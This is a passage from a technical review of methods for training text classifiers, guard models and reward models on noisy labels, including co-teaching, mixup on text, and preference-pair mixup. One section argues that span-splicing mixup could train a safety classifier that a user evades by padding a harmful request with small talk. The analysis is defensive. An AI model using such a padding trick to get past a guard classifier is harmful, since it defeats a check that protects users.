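The rule-made errors appear only in small datasets, in languages that required the multilingual version of BERT. Zhu and colleagues did not inject random errors into these Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, so dataset size or language could explain some of the difference. Two later studies put different errors into the same texts.

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) uses 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, translated into English. Each product belongs to one of 5,692 categories. Of the products, 15% had been in the wrong category, and customers or Allegro's own experts had identified the right one. The researchers also made versions with artificial errors in 15% of the labels. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, for ten epochs on each version.

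Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SemEval in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. The dataset has 1,749 training sentences, and the task is to name the relationship between two things in each sentence. They compared labels with 50% artificial errors to labels with about 16% errors produced by 164 expert-written rules. Both studies used noisy validation sets and clean test sets. Accuracies are in per cent.

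| Texts and errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, 50% uniform | 65.1 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| SemEval, 50% artificial, dependent on the text | 59.8 | 67.1 | 73.2 |
| SemEval, 16% rule-made | 84.1 | 79.0 | 85.9 |
| Product titles, 15% uniform | 72.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Product titles, 15% between easily confused categories | 70.8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Product titles, 15% real | 63.7 | 63.3 | 63.7 |

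Accuracy on the product titles was 74.9% with clean labels, so uniform errors lowered it by 3 points and the same number of real errors lowered it by 11. The dataset cannot explain this difference. None of the nine defences Rączkowska and colleagues tested, including mixup, noticeably improved accuracy with the real errors, and three lowered it by 2 to 5 points.

They also checked what the network predicted for mislabelled titles that it had not trained on. With uniform errors, it almost never predicted the recorded wrong category. With the real errors, it predicted that category for up to 70% of titles. It had learned the sellers' habits, such as listing all-season tyres under "summer tyres" or safety shoes under "ankle boots". The researchers call this memorisation, but a network cannot memorise the label of a title it has never seen. In many categories, more than half of the labels were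 wrong.

The simplest form of small-loss selection drops the 15% of each batch with the largest losses. It raised the score by 0.6 points on uniform errors but lowered it by 4.6 on real ones. It also lowered the score by 3.6 to 5.2 points on artificial errors that depended only on the category, so patterns in the text cannot fully explain the drop. Many categories have few products, and Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that dropping examples removes information about these categories that the network cannot recover.

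On SemEval, co-teaching gained 5 points on uniform errors, more than Zhu and colleagues' limit of 4, and 7 points on artificial errors that depended on the text. Errors that depend on the text are evidently not always hard to find. Ye and colleagues note that these artificial errors changed considerably with the random seed, so their pattern was probably arbitrary and difficult to learn. A labelling rule or a seller's habit is simpler, and co-teaching lost 5 points on the labels made by rules.

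### Consensus, ensembles and neighbouring texts

In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) tested other methods on the same Hausa and Yorùbá headlines. The best was CETA, which attaches two classifiers to one copy of BERT and trains them on examples where they agree. It reached 49.3% on Hausa and 68.1% on Yorùbá, 2.3 and 3.4 points above their baseline. Combining several classifiers trained on different parts of the data gained 0.2 points on Hausa and 2.9 on Yorùbá.

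Agro and Aldarmaki's baseline accuracies and standard deviations match those in Zhu and colleagues to two decimals, so they appear to have copied these figures instead of running BERT again with their own settings. This weakens their comparison because the settings clearly affect the results. Agro and Aldarmaki got 48.1% from co-teaching on Hausa, while Zhu and colleagues got 31.7%. Co-teaching's collapse on Hausa may therefore be specific to one set-up, although neither study found that it helped much.

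They also tried cleaning the data before training by removing examples whose loss was above a threshold. As in SelectMix, they split the data so that no model scored an example it had trained on. The filtering lowered the label error rate from 50% to 47% on Hausa and from 33% to 31% on Yorùbá. Accuracy barely changed on Hausa and fell by 2.6 points on Yorùbá. This result agrees with the poor separation of losses that Zhu and colleagues measured, but the thresholds tried, between 6 and 8, were also very high. A loss of 6 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.25%.

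The methods handled disagreements between annotators no better. Agro and Aldarmaki took two datasets with several human labels per example and replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the accepted labels with others that annotators had given. One dataset covers the part of speech of words in tweets, and the other covers whether one sentence follows from another. No method improved on ordinary training by as much as one point in any of the six settings, and co-teaching and CETA did slightly worse than ordinary training in all six.

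Some of these "errors" are debatable. In one example, children in a classroom are watching a woman at the front, and the question is whether it follows that she is teaching them. The accepted answer is no, so a label of "yes" counts as an error. A method that removed such labels would mostly remove reasonable opinions.

SiDyP, Ye and colleagues' own method, has the best results in the SemEval rows of the table above. It flags texts whose embeddings stay far from their recorded class during training, then takes candidate labels from similar texts that it did not flag. A second model learns from these candidates to infer the correct label from the text and its recorded label. Ye and colleagues designed SiDyP for labels written by language models, which developers increasingly use in place of human annotators. When Llama-3-70B labelled SemEval, about half the labels were wrong. With these labels,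 SiDyP raised BERT's accuracy from 51.6% to 64.3%, while co-teaching reached 52.5%.

The gain was much smaller on a set of newsgroup posts, from 71.2% to 72.7%, and Llama's own answers on the test posts were better, at 74.0%. SiDyP also relies on similar texts mostly having correct labels. If annotators share a bias, similar texts will have similar errors, and comparing a text with its neighbours will make a wrong label look correct.

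### Larger models and preference pairs

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) provides a partial test on larger models. It trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to write a Yelp review's label (positive or negative) after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels at random.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
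| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

On the IMDB reviews with 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2 was about as accurate as BERT with early stopping. Qwen2 lost far more accuracy than the smaller GPT-2, so size alone did not protect the models. Llama-2 was more accurate with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so a difference of a few points may not be meaningful. All three models are now old, and the study did not test structured errors or defences.

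The BERT result therefore carries over only in part. There is some evidence that a model about 60 times larger also tolerates moderate random errors. The evidence of failure on structured errors comes from BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. However, that failure probably occurs because a simple pattern of errors is easy to learn, which gives no reason to expect a more capable model to avoid it.

With preference pairs, unlike news topics, small-loss selection would discard close calls before any clear pair with a correct label. A reward model that correctly puts a close pair at 55% has a loss of 0.60 if the label agrees with the majority and 0.80 if it does not, while a correctly labelled clear pair with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.007. Small-loss selection would also keep biased labels if the annotators favoured long answers and the reward model had learned to do the same, because those labels would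 have small losses too.

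## Mixup on text and in safety classifiers

*Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) gives discrete inputs as one reason mixup is hard to apply to text. A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an arbitrary number in a fixed vocabulary. A brightness halfway between two pixels is always a valid brightness, but a number halfway between two tokens can belong to an unrelated word. If "cat" is entry 4,000 and "truck" is entry 6,000, entry 5,000 could be "Tuesday". Sentences also differ in length, and the fifth word of one has no particular connection with the fifth word of another.

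Researchers have instead averaged embeddings, averaged the vectors inside a network, or pasted part of one text into another.

### Averaging word or sentence embeddings

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, tried two versions of mixup on text. Their wordMixup pads the shorter sentence with zeros and averages the two word embeddings at each position, before the network processes either sentence. Their senMixup averages the two sentence embeddings that the network produces, just before the output layer. Both versions use the same weight λ to average the labels as to average the embeddings, as mixup does on images, and draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1.

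They tested both on five datasets of questions, film reviews and other sentences, each with about 6,000 to 12,000 examples. When the networks started with random word embeddings and could adjust them, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points with a convolutional network and by 0.7 to 4.0 points with an LSTM, an older network that reads one word at a time. Neither version was consistently better. On one set of film reviews with two classes, both lowered accuracy when the embeddings were fixed, by almost 3 points with random embeddings and about 1 point with pre-trained ones. A network with fewer adjustable parameters needs a method that limits overfitting less, which may explain these drops in accuracy.

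### Averaging hidden states

A network such as BERT computes a new vector for each token at every layer, and these vectors are its hidden states. TMix, which Chen, Yang and Yang (2020) introduced in *MixText*, works as follows:

1. Pick layer 7, 9 or 12 of BERT's 12 layers at random for each batch.
2. Run both texts separately up to that layer.
3. Average their hidden states, with weights λ and 1 − λ.
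4. Run the blend through the remaining layers, and train the output to match the average of the labels.

They replace λ with 1 − λ whenever it is below 0.5, so the first text always dominates.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent without and with TMix, averaged over three runs, for three sizes of training set.

| Dataset | 10 labels per class | 200 per class | 2,500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
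| AG-News | 69.5 → 74.1 | 87.5 → 88.1 | 90.8 → 91.0 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 95.2 → 96.8 | 98.5 → 98.7 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers (question topics) | 56.2 → 58.6 | 69.3 → 69.8 | 73.2 → 73.5 |
| IMDB | 67.5 → 69.3 | 86.9 → 87.4 | 89.8 → 90.3 |

The choice of layers affected accuracy on AG-News with 10 labels per class. Mixing only at the embeddings and the first two layers gave 69.3%, no better than ordinary training, and adding layer 6 to the chosen set lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 72.2%. But in the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, mixing worked best near the input. Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT's later layers represent meaning, while its early ones represent surface features such as sentence length. The AG-News differences come from models trained on only 40 articles, however, so chance could account for some of them.

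### Splicing spans

*SSMix* (Yoon, Kim and Park, 2021) mixes the texts themselves. It measures each token's influence by the size of the loss gradient at its embedding, then replaces the least influential span of one text with the most influential span of the same length from another. Each text's share of the tokens determines the weight of its label. If 2 of 10 tokens come from a positive review and the rest from a negative one, the target is 20% positive. In the paper's experiments, the span was about a tenth of the text.

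They compared SSMix with the other two approaches on BERT. They also ran a control that replaces random tokens with an unknown-word marker and leaves the label unchanged. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of their datasets, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and training examples | No mixup | Word embeddings | Hidden states | SSMix | Unknown-word control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (pairs of sentences), 393,000 | 84.27 | 84.35 | 84.33 | 84.54 | 84.46 |
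| SST-2 (film reviews), 67,000 | 92.96 | 93.03 | 93.03 | 93.10 | 93.10 |
| RTE (pairs of sentences), 2,500 | 65.56 | 67.73 | 66.86 | 67.22 | 66.86 |
| TREC (questions in 47 classes), 5,500 | 86.68 | 90.04 | 90.16 | 90.24 | 89.24 |

On TREC, the control gained 2.6 points without mixing any labels, compared with 3.6 for SSMix. The comparison also gave mixup an advantage. The mixup models started from the best ordinary model and trained for five more epochs, so longer training could explain part of their gain. Yoon and colleagues also reported whichever score was higher, with or without mixup, so their results could not show mixup lowering a score.

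*Interdisciplinary Fairness in Imbalanced Research Proposal Topic Inference* (2023), however, compared ways of mixing research proposals and found that splicing pieces of text together did worse than averaging word embeddings, hidden states or whole documents.

### Few labels and wrong labels

None of these three original experiments added label errors. Their gains came mostly from small training sets, where a network can memorise the few correct examples and miss the general pattern. On AG-News, TMix gained 4.6 points with 10 labels per class and 0.2 points with 2,500. These gains may not carry over to a developer who has tens of thousands of labels, some of them wrong.

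In *SelfMix*, Qiao, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested mixing on texts with wrong labels as one part of a longer procedure. They trained BERT briefly, fitted two bell curves to the losses of the training examples, and replaced the labels of examples that probably belonged to the high-loss group with soft labels from BERT's own predictions. They then averaged the embeddings and labels of random pairs of texts from the whole set. Two further loss terms encouraged confident and consistent predictions.

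The table gives accuracy with 40% errors that depend on the class, at the best epoch and then at the last.

| Dataset | BERT | Co-teaching | SelfMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6 classes) | 89.0 / 69.9 | 92.8 / 90.1 | 94.1 / 93.8 |
| AG-News | 91.6 / 74.0 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 92.8 / 92.4 |
| IMDB | 87.7 / 61.8 | 88.5 / 84.4 | 90.2 / 90.1 |

SelfMix prevented nearly all of the late decline, but stopping BERT at its best epoch would have come within 1.2 points of it on AG-News and 2.5 on IMDB. The figures also cover the whole procedure, so most of the gain may have come from erasing suspicious labels rather than mixup, as most of SelectMix's gain came from relabelling. Qiao and colleagues report that SelfMix also outperformed other methods when the errors depended on the text. They created these errors by flipping the labels of texts close to another model's decision boundary, so the wrong labels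 fell on ambiguous texts and did not follow a simple rule. On Allegro's product titles, where the real errors followed sellers' habits, plain mixup did not noticeably help.

### Toxicity classifiers and guard models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report the clearest numbers for a safety classifier in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Because classifiers often learn to associate mentions of some identities, such as a religion or a race, with toxicity, the researchers measured both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of identity and label. Some groups are very small. The smallest has 1,003 of the 148,304 training comments in the version of the dataset that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023)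 describe in *Change is Hard*.

Yao and colleagues' own method, LISA, mixes comments that mention different identities. On CivilComments it paired only comments with the same label, so it never averaged a toxic label with a non-toxic one.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Extra weight for small groups | 89.8 | 69.2 |
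| Plain mixup | 90.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixup within one group | 90.8 | 69.2 |
| LISA (same label, different identities) | 89.2 | 72.6 |

Plain mixup raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but slightly lowered average accuracy. Giving small groups extra weight, without mixing, did slightly better, and both methods that kept labels unmixed beat plain mixup on the worst group. The gain therefore doesn't seem to require averaging labels.

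*Fair Mixup* (2021) also aims at fairness. It encodes comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset as BERT embeddings, trains a three-layer network on them, and blends examples from different groups. Over ten random splits, it achieved a better trade-off between precision and equal treatment of the groups than the methods it was compared with. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) found that learning from blends was the useful part of Fair Mixup, and that its group balancing and its penalty for unfairness during training made results worse.

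These experiments tested fairness between groups, not resistance to wrong labels. No published work appears to test mixup in a toxicity classifier or guard model trained on noisy labels, or to train any guard model with mixup. Recent practice is simpler. For example, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) fine-tuned guard models such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with the usual loss on the verdict tokens. Only 3.6% of its training pairs were harmful, so it resampled the data to raise that share to 20%.

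### Why harmfulness does not average

Safety classification poses a further difficulty for mixup that classifying topics or film reviews mostly does not. No experiment seems to have tested the argument that follows.

An article that is 30% about sport and 70% about business can reasonably have a label of 0.3 sport, but a careful judge would give a harm label of 1 to a message that is 30% instructions for making a nerve agent and 70% small talk, because a message is harmful if any part of it is. The label of a splice should therefore be close to the higher of the two original labels, unless the cut has removed what made the text dangerous.

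SSMix would work badly for a safety classifier. It would take the span that most influenced the classifier's verdict on a harmful text, paste it into a harmless chat, and set the target to about 0.1. The resulting errors are structured and one-sided, since they all make harmful content look safer. A classifier trained on them could learn to judge a text by the proportion of it that is harmful, and a user could then get a dangerous request past it by adding small talk.

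The error would also affect most of the harmful examples. If 20% of the texts are harmful and texts are paired at random, eight out of nine blends that contain a harmful text also contain a harmless one.

Averaging vectors seems safer when the result does not represent a message that someone could send, which depends on the kind of vector. *Improving short text classification through global augmentation methods* (2019) notes that mixup also works on bag-of-words vectors, which record only how often each word occurs. If the entries are word frequencies, averaging a dangerous text and a harmless one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives exactly the vector of a message that contains both in those proportions, so the wrong label applies to a message that someone could write.

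Something similar can happen in BERT. Chen and colleagues form the final embedding by averaging all the token vectors. If a token's vector did not depend on its neighbours, a spliced message would again have the same embedding as the blend. In practice the vectors do depend on the neighbours, so BERT can learn to give the spliced message a different embedding, but TMix does not force it to. Chen and colleagues justify the method by citing evidence that a blend of two hidden vectors decodes into a sentence that mixes both meanings. If that holds for harmful texts, the blend represents a message with some dangerous content, and 0.3 is the wrong label.

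One defense of mixup is that the blends need not represent anything, because they only stop the network from becoming overconfident. This is most plausible when mixing happens just before a linear output layer, as in senMixup. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful text a score of s and a harmless one −s, before σ turns the scores into probabilities. A blend of 30% of the harmful text and 70% of the harmless one then scores 0.3s − 0.7s = −0.4s. A target of 0.3 requires a score of −0.85, so s should be 2.1, which gives the original texts probabilities of 89% and 11%. The classifier still ranks the harmful text above the harmless one but is less certain of both. After mixing at layer 7, however, five more layers process the blend, and they can learn to give partly harmful content a low score.

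In Yoon and colleagues' control, hiding random words achieved most of SSMix's gain, which gives the reply some support. It also weakens the case for averaging labels, because if regularisation is all that matters, a developer can get much of it by hiding words, without creating wrong labels. Mixed labels could also make middling scores harder to interpret. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) treats such scores as a sign of uncertainty, and sends prompts to human annotators when three classifiers give them an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. A classifier trained on averaged labels might also give middling scores to messages in which one half is plainly harmful.

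Mixing only texts with the same label, as LISA did on CivilComments, avoids the problem but doesn't soften wrong labels. If an annotator has marked a dangerous message as safe, this method blends it only with other texts marked safe, so the target for every blend is fully safe. Blending may still make the message harder to memorise.

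## Mixup on preference data

Mixing two preference pairs means combining four responses to two different prompts. The obvious way is to take a weighted average of the preferred responses' embeddings and another of the rejected responses' embeddings, using the same weight λ for both. No text corresponds to the result, but a reward model that takes embeddings as input can still score it. For the simplest kind of reward model, algebra shows exactly how mixing changes the influence of a flipped label. The derivation below does not come from a published paper, and no experiment seems to have tested its predictions.

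### Averaging difference vectors

Suppose a language model supplies an embedding e for each prompt and response, and does not change during training. The reward model is a linear head: a list w with one weight for each number in the embedding. The score is the weighted sum w · e, so the margin of a pair is

m = w · e⁺ − w · e⁻ = w · d, with d = e⁺ − e⁻.

Only the difference vector d matters, and a flipped label reverses its direction. Mixing two pairs averages their difference vectors and therefore their margins:

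d̃ = λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂

m̃ = λm₁ + (1 − λ)m₂.

A training step on a single pair moves w along d by an amount proportional to σ(−m), which is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded label. On a blend, the step moves w along d̃ by an amount proportional to σ(−m̃), so the first pair has a gradient weight of λσ(−m̃) and the second has (1 − λ)σ(−m̃).

For example, a correctly labelled pair might have a margin of 2 and a flipped pair a margin of −1.5. The negative margin means that the reward model already ranks the flipped pair's responses correctly, so any step towards the flipped label pushes the model away from the correct ranking.

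| Training example | Margin | Weight of flipped pair | Weight of correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair alone | −1.5 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Blend, 30% flipped pair | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Blend, 70% flipped pair | −0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Without blending, the flipped pair has almost seven times the weight of the correct one. In a blend where every value of λ is equally likely, its average weight is 0.29 and the correct pair's is 0.16, a ratio of 1.8. The correct pair's positive margin raises the margin of the blend, which makes the whole step smaller. Blending two flipped pairs doesn't have this effect, so the protection weakens as the flip rate rises.

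### Why the order of the responses matters

Preference datasets commonly store the preferred response first. Every pair then has the label 1, and the average of any two labels is also 1. Mixup on data in this form therefore never produces the soft labels that penalised overconfidence in the image experiments.

To get soft labels, the developer has to shuffle the two responses within each pair and label the pair 1 if the first is preferred and 0 if the second is. About half of the blends then combine a 1 with a 0. If λ is 0.7 and the first pair is labeled 1, such a blend has a target of 0.7 and a difference vector of 0.7d₁ − 0.3d₂. When both original pairs have a margin of m, the loss on the blend is lowest at m = 2.1, the same value as for the blend of a harmful and a harmless text.

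The other half of the blends combine examples with the same label and still push the margins up. With λ fixed at 0.7 and all margins equal, the upward and downward pushes balance at a margin of 3.3, or a probability of 96%, whereas ordinary training on single labels puts no limit on the margin.

Ordinary training gives the same result whichever response is stored first, because swapping the responses and flipping the label leaves the loss unchanged. With mixup, two developers who run the same code on the same judgements could get different reward models if only one of them stored the preferred response first.

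The soft labels that shuffling produces are often wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct target for the blend above is σ(0.7m₁ − 0.3m₂). For two pairs with a true margin of 2, this is 0.69, close to the mixed label of 0.7. For two clear pairs with a margin of 5 it is 0.88, and for two close calls with a margin of 0.2 it is 0.52. Mixup thus makes the reward model underconfident about clear pairs and overconfident about close calls. This resembles the mismatch that Liu, Wang and colleagues described for images.

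### Memorised flips and shared bias

The smaller gradient weights slow the learning of a flipped label but may not prevent it. Embeddings can have thousands of dimensions, and if there are fewer pairs than dimensions and no difference vector is a combination of the others, some w gives every pair a positive margin, including the flipped ones. If the preferred response is stored first, the same w also satisfies every blend, because an average of positive margins is positive. Shuffling limits how large the margins become, but mixup treats all recorded labels alike, so the flipped pairs would end training with the same margin as the correct ones. The developer would still need to stop training early or have many more pairs than dimensions. With that many pairs, usually no w can fit all the random flips.

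Mixing preference pairs leaves the average difference vector between chosen and rejected responses unchanged and reduces the variation around it. An even blend of two independent pairs has half the variance of a single pair. Flipping 20% of the labels at random shrinks the average vector to 60% of its length without changing its direction, so reducing the variation helps the reward model find that direction. A bias shared by annotators changes the direction of the average vector, so neither mixing nor unlimited data removes it.

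For example, suppose each pair is described by its differences in quality and length. The better response is always one unit higher in quality, and it is one unit longer in half of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. With correct labels, the average difference vector is (1, 0), so length is not rewarded. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, the average becomes (0.6, 0). If they instead flip 40% of the labels on pairs where the better response is shorter, and none of the others, the same number of labels is wrong but the average is (0.6, 0.4).

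When w starts at zero, every pair has the same gradient weight, so the first step over the whole dataset moves w in the direction of this average, with or without mixup. After that step, a response that is one unit worse but two units longer than another scores higher, by −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 on this scale. Blending more pairs only makes the preference for length easier to learn.

### What changes in a deep network

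The algebra holds only if the score of a blend is the average of the scores. This is no longer true when more layers follow the mixing point, as they do when a network mixes hidden states. A blend of two preferred responses can then score above or below both, so its margin is not the average of the original margins, and the weights in the table do not apply. The difference vector also no longer fully describes a pair, because adding the same vector to both responses can change the margin.

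Fine-tuning the language model creates another difficulty, even if mixing happens just before a linear head. The gradient weights are still correct at each step, but the network can shift the embedding of one mislabelled response until the pair fits its label. The argument about dimensions no longer gives a number of pairs that would be enough to prevent this.

### Mixing segments of robot behaviour

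Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences can mix inputs more easily. An annotator, or a program simulating one, compares two short segments of behaviour. Each segment is a series of states and actions recorded as numbers, such as joint positions and motor commands, so researchers can average two segments of equal length directly. The average may still be physically impossible. For example, averaging a state where the gripper is to the left of a box with one where it is to the right can put the gripper inside the box.

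Heo, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed MCP in *Mixing Corrupted Preferences* (*Knowledge-Based Systems*), a method that augments preference data to reduce the damage from corrupted labels. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) compared MCP with their own method, which learns how far to trust each teacher and can reverse a teacher's labels. They also tested PEBBLE, a standard method with no defence against noise, and the filter for noisy preferences from *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024).

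Four simulated teachers each labelled different pairs of segments. In one condition, three teachers were reliable and the fourth systematically preferred the worse segment. On Sweep-Into, a task for a simulated robot arm, MCP and PEBBLE had success rates that stayed near zero. Hosseini and colleagues' method reached about 85% and RIME about half that, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 100%. When the fourth teacher answered at random, every method learned the task, but MCP and PEBBLE finished with lower success rates than the other two.

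Hosseini and colleagues note that MCP was designed for individual wrong labels, so a reversed teacher falls outside its intended use. However, a method that ignores who gave each label cannot distinguish a reversed teacher from scattered errors. If pairs are assigned to teachers at random, the reversed teacher flips about 25% of all labels and the random one about 12.5%, in addition to the reliable teachers' ordinary inconsistency. The comparison is some evidence that MCP tolerates the lower rate much better than the higher one.

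These results are weak evidence about mixup in general. They come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and robot training magnifies early mistakes, because a poor reward model produces poor behaviour and the teachers then compare segments of that behaviour. A chatbot reward model trained once on a fixed dataset does not have this problem. The reward model in these experiments was also a nonlinear network that added up rewards over time, so the linear derivation does not predict its results.

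### Synthetic embeddings in LENS

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) expand a small preference dataset by creating extra pairs from embeddings, without averaging different pairs. They believe their method, LENS, is the first to create training data for language-model reward models in this way. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a distribution of possible codes and learns to reconstruct the input from a code drawn from that distribution.

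1. Run each prompt and response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keep the final embedding, which has 4,096 numbers.
2. Train the VAE to compress the embeddings to 16 numbers and reconstruct them. An extra term in the loss pushes the codes of preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. Add a little random noise to each code, and keep the altered codes that the VAE considers most likely.
4. Decode them into new embeddings, and combine preferred embeddings with rejected ones to form new pairs.
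5. Train a small two-layer reward model on the original and synthetic pairs with the usual loss.

Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much a synthetic pair's margin can fall. Let r* be the best possible reward function, and let ê⁺ and ê⁻ be the synthetic versions of e⁺ and e⁻. With high probability,

r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2L(Gt + ε_rec)^α.

Here t limits the size of the added noise, and ε_rec is the largest reconstruction error. G limits how quickly the decoder's output changes with the code, while L and α limit how quickly the reward changes with the embedding. If the original margin is large and the final term is small, the synthetic pair keeps the original's ranking. In a check with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, the average margin fell only from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of the rankings stayed the same. The other 6% are new label errors, probably concentrated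 among pairs with small original margins.

A flipped pair has a negative original margin. The same argument with the two responses exchanged shows that the synthetic margin cannot rise above it by more than the bound's final term, so a clearly wrong label produces several clearly wrong pairs. The bound covers only synthetic pairs whose two responses come from the same original pair. The formula for the enlarged dataset, taken literally, also allows a preferred response to one prompt to be paired with a rejected response to another, although no annotator compared them.

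Tao and colleagues claim in a second theorem that enough synthetic data improves the reward model if the original dataset is large enough, and they estimate that 66 pairs suffice. However, their proof mistakenly reverses an inequality. With their estimates, the error bound with unlimited synthetic data, divided by the bound with none, is about 0.37 × N^0.24, where N is the number of original pairs. Unlimited synthetic data therefore lowers the bound only when N is below 66, and at N = 1,000 it multiplies the bound by 1.9. An upper bound can rise while the error itself falls, so this does not show that LENS does harm, but the evidence that it helps has to come from the experiments.

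Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from TL;DR, and enlarged each set up to eightfold. The base model wrote 16 responses to each test prompt, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the average score that Skywork, a separate gold reward model, gave the chosen responses. In each cell, the first number is for the 1,000 original pairs and the second is for the eightfold dataset.

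| Source of the extra pairs | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text, whole reward model fine-tuned | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
| Generated text, small model on embeddings | 1.43 → 1.73 | 0.78 → 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Embeddings drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.43 |
| LENS | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |

LENS did better than generating new responses, even though a reward model trained on the full dataset of over 100,000 pairs had ranked the generated ones. It also cut generation time from 3.6 hours to 0.2. Enlarging the data fourfold with LENS raised the score for all six base models tested, from Gemma-2B (0.29 to 0.64) to Qwen-2.5-14B (1.27 to 2.05). However, the same gold model scored every method, so any bias it shares with LENS would inflate the gain.

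Adding noise directly to embeddings failed, which suggests that arbitrary changes to an embedding help little. Mixup may have the same problem, because the average of two embeddings may lie in a region where no real response does. Tao and colleagues did not include mixup in their comparisons, so its performance on the same 1,000 pairs is unknown.

The LENS experiments did not add label errors either. HH-RLHF already contains plenty of disagreement, so LENS evidently works with some noise, but the experiments do not show whether its advantage grows or shrinks as labels get worse. The design of its VAE suggests that LENS might do more than copy mistakes. The VAE encodes preferred and rejected responses with separate final layers, and when the two shared all layers, the score fell from 1.96 to 1.47, barely above the score without extra data. The recorded label therefore influences the synthetic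 embedding. A good response wrongly marked as rejected might get an embedding like that of a typical rejected response, which would weaken the effect of a random error. If annotators favoured long answers, the final layer for preferred responses could learn to make their embeddings resemble those of longer answers, which would strengthen the bias.

### Mixed images as rejected examples in MergeMix

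*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses mixing to create preferences for models that answer questions about images. It starts with an image, a question and a reference answer, and makes a second version of the image by replacing the less important patches with patches from another image. Both versions keep the same question and reference answer. The clean image counts as preferred and the mixed one as rejected, because the model should find the reference answer more likely given the clean image.

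The loss is a variant of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no starting model for comparison and divides each log probability by the length of the response. If y is the answer, |y| its length, x the clean input, x̂ the mixed input and λ the share of the original image that remains, the loss is

loss = −log σ((β/|y|) log π(y|x) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x̂) − (1 − λ)).

The final term increases the required gap as less of the original image remains, from 0.1 with 90% remaining to 0.7 with 30%. When the model assigns the answer the same probability with both images, the gradient weight is 0.52 at 90% and 0.67 at 30%, so the mixing ratio has only a moderate effect on the size of a step.

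The labels comparing the images are generated automatically, so they contain no human choice to flip, but they can still be wrong. If the question is about the colour of a car and the mixed image still shows the whole car, the reference answer is equally good for both images. If an annotator wrote a wrong reference answer, training makes the model more likely to give that answer for the clean image. Jin and colleagues' scheme could not replace mixup on human preference pairs, because it never combines two human judgements. It does offer a way to use λ as a required margin instead of a soft label, which would give different blends different targets even when every dataset entry has the preferred response first.

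### Numerical ratings

Some developers ask annotators to rate single responses, for example from 1 to 5, and train the reward model to predict the rating, which is a regression task. Because ratings are ordered, averaging them is more natural than averaging classes. Ordinary mixup can still produce poor labels. An equal mix of the embeddings of a response rated 1 and one rated 5 gets a rating of 3, even if it doesn't resemble the embedding of a mediocre response.

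Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *C-Mixup*, reduce this problem by mostly mixing examples with similar labels. Given an example with label yᵢ, they choose a partner with label yⱼ with probability proportional to

exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / 2s²),

where s is the bandwidth. With s = 1, a partner whose rating differs by one point is 61% as likely as one with the same rating, and a partner that differs by four points is 0.03% as likely. On the five datasets where they tested it on new data of the same kind as the training data, they report an improvement of 6.6% over the best earlier method.

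Mixing responses with similar ratings works less well when the ratings are wrong. A response that deserves a 1 but was rated 5 will mix mainly with other responses rated 4 or 5, so the blended rating stays high. Mixing texts with the same harm label has the same weakness. A larger bandwidth would dilute the error more, but it would also blend less similar examples.

Hwang, Kim and Whang (2024), in *RC-Mixup*, found this trade-off on manufacturing data when they added random Gaussian noise to the labels. The best bandwidth increased with the amount of noise, and the error of C-Mixup rose as much as that of ordinary training. Their own method starts with a few rounds of C-Mixup on all the data, then repeats three steps:

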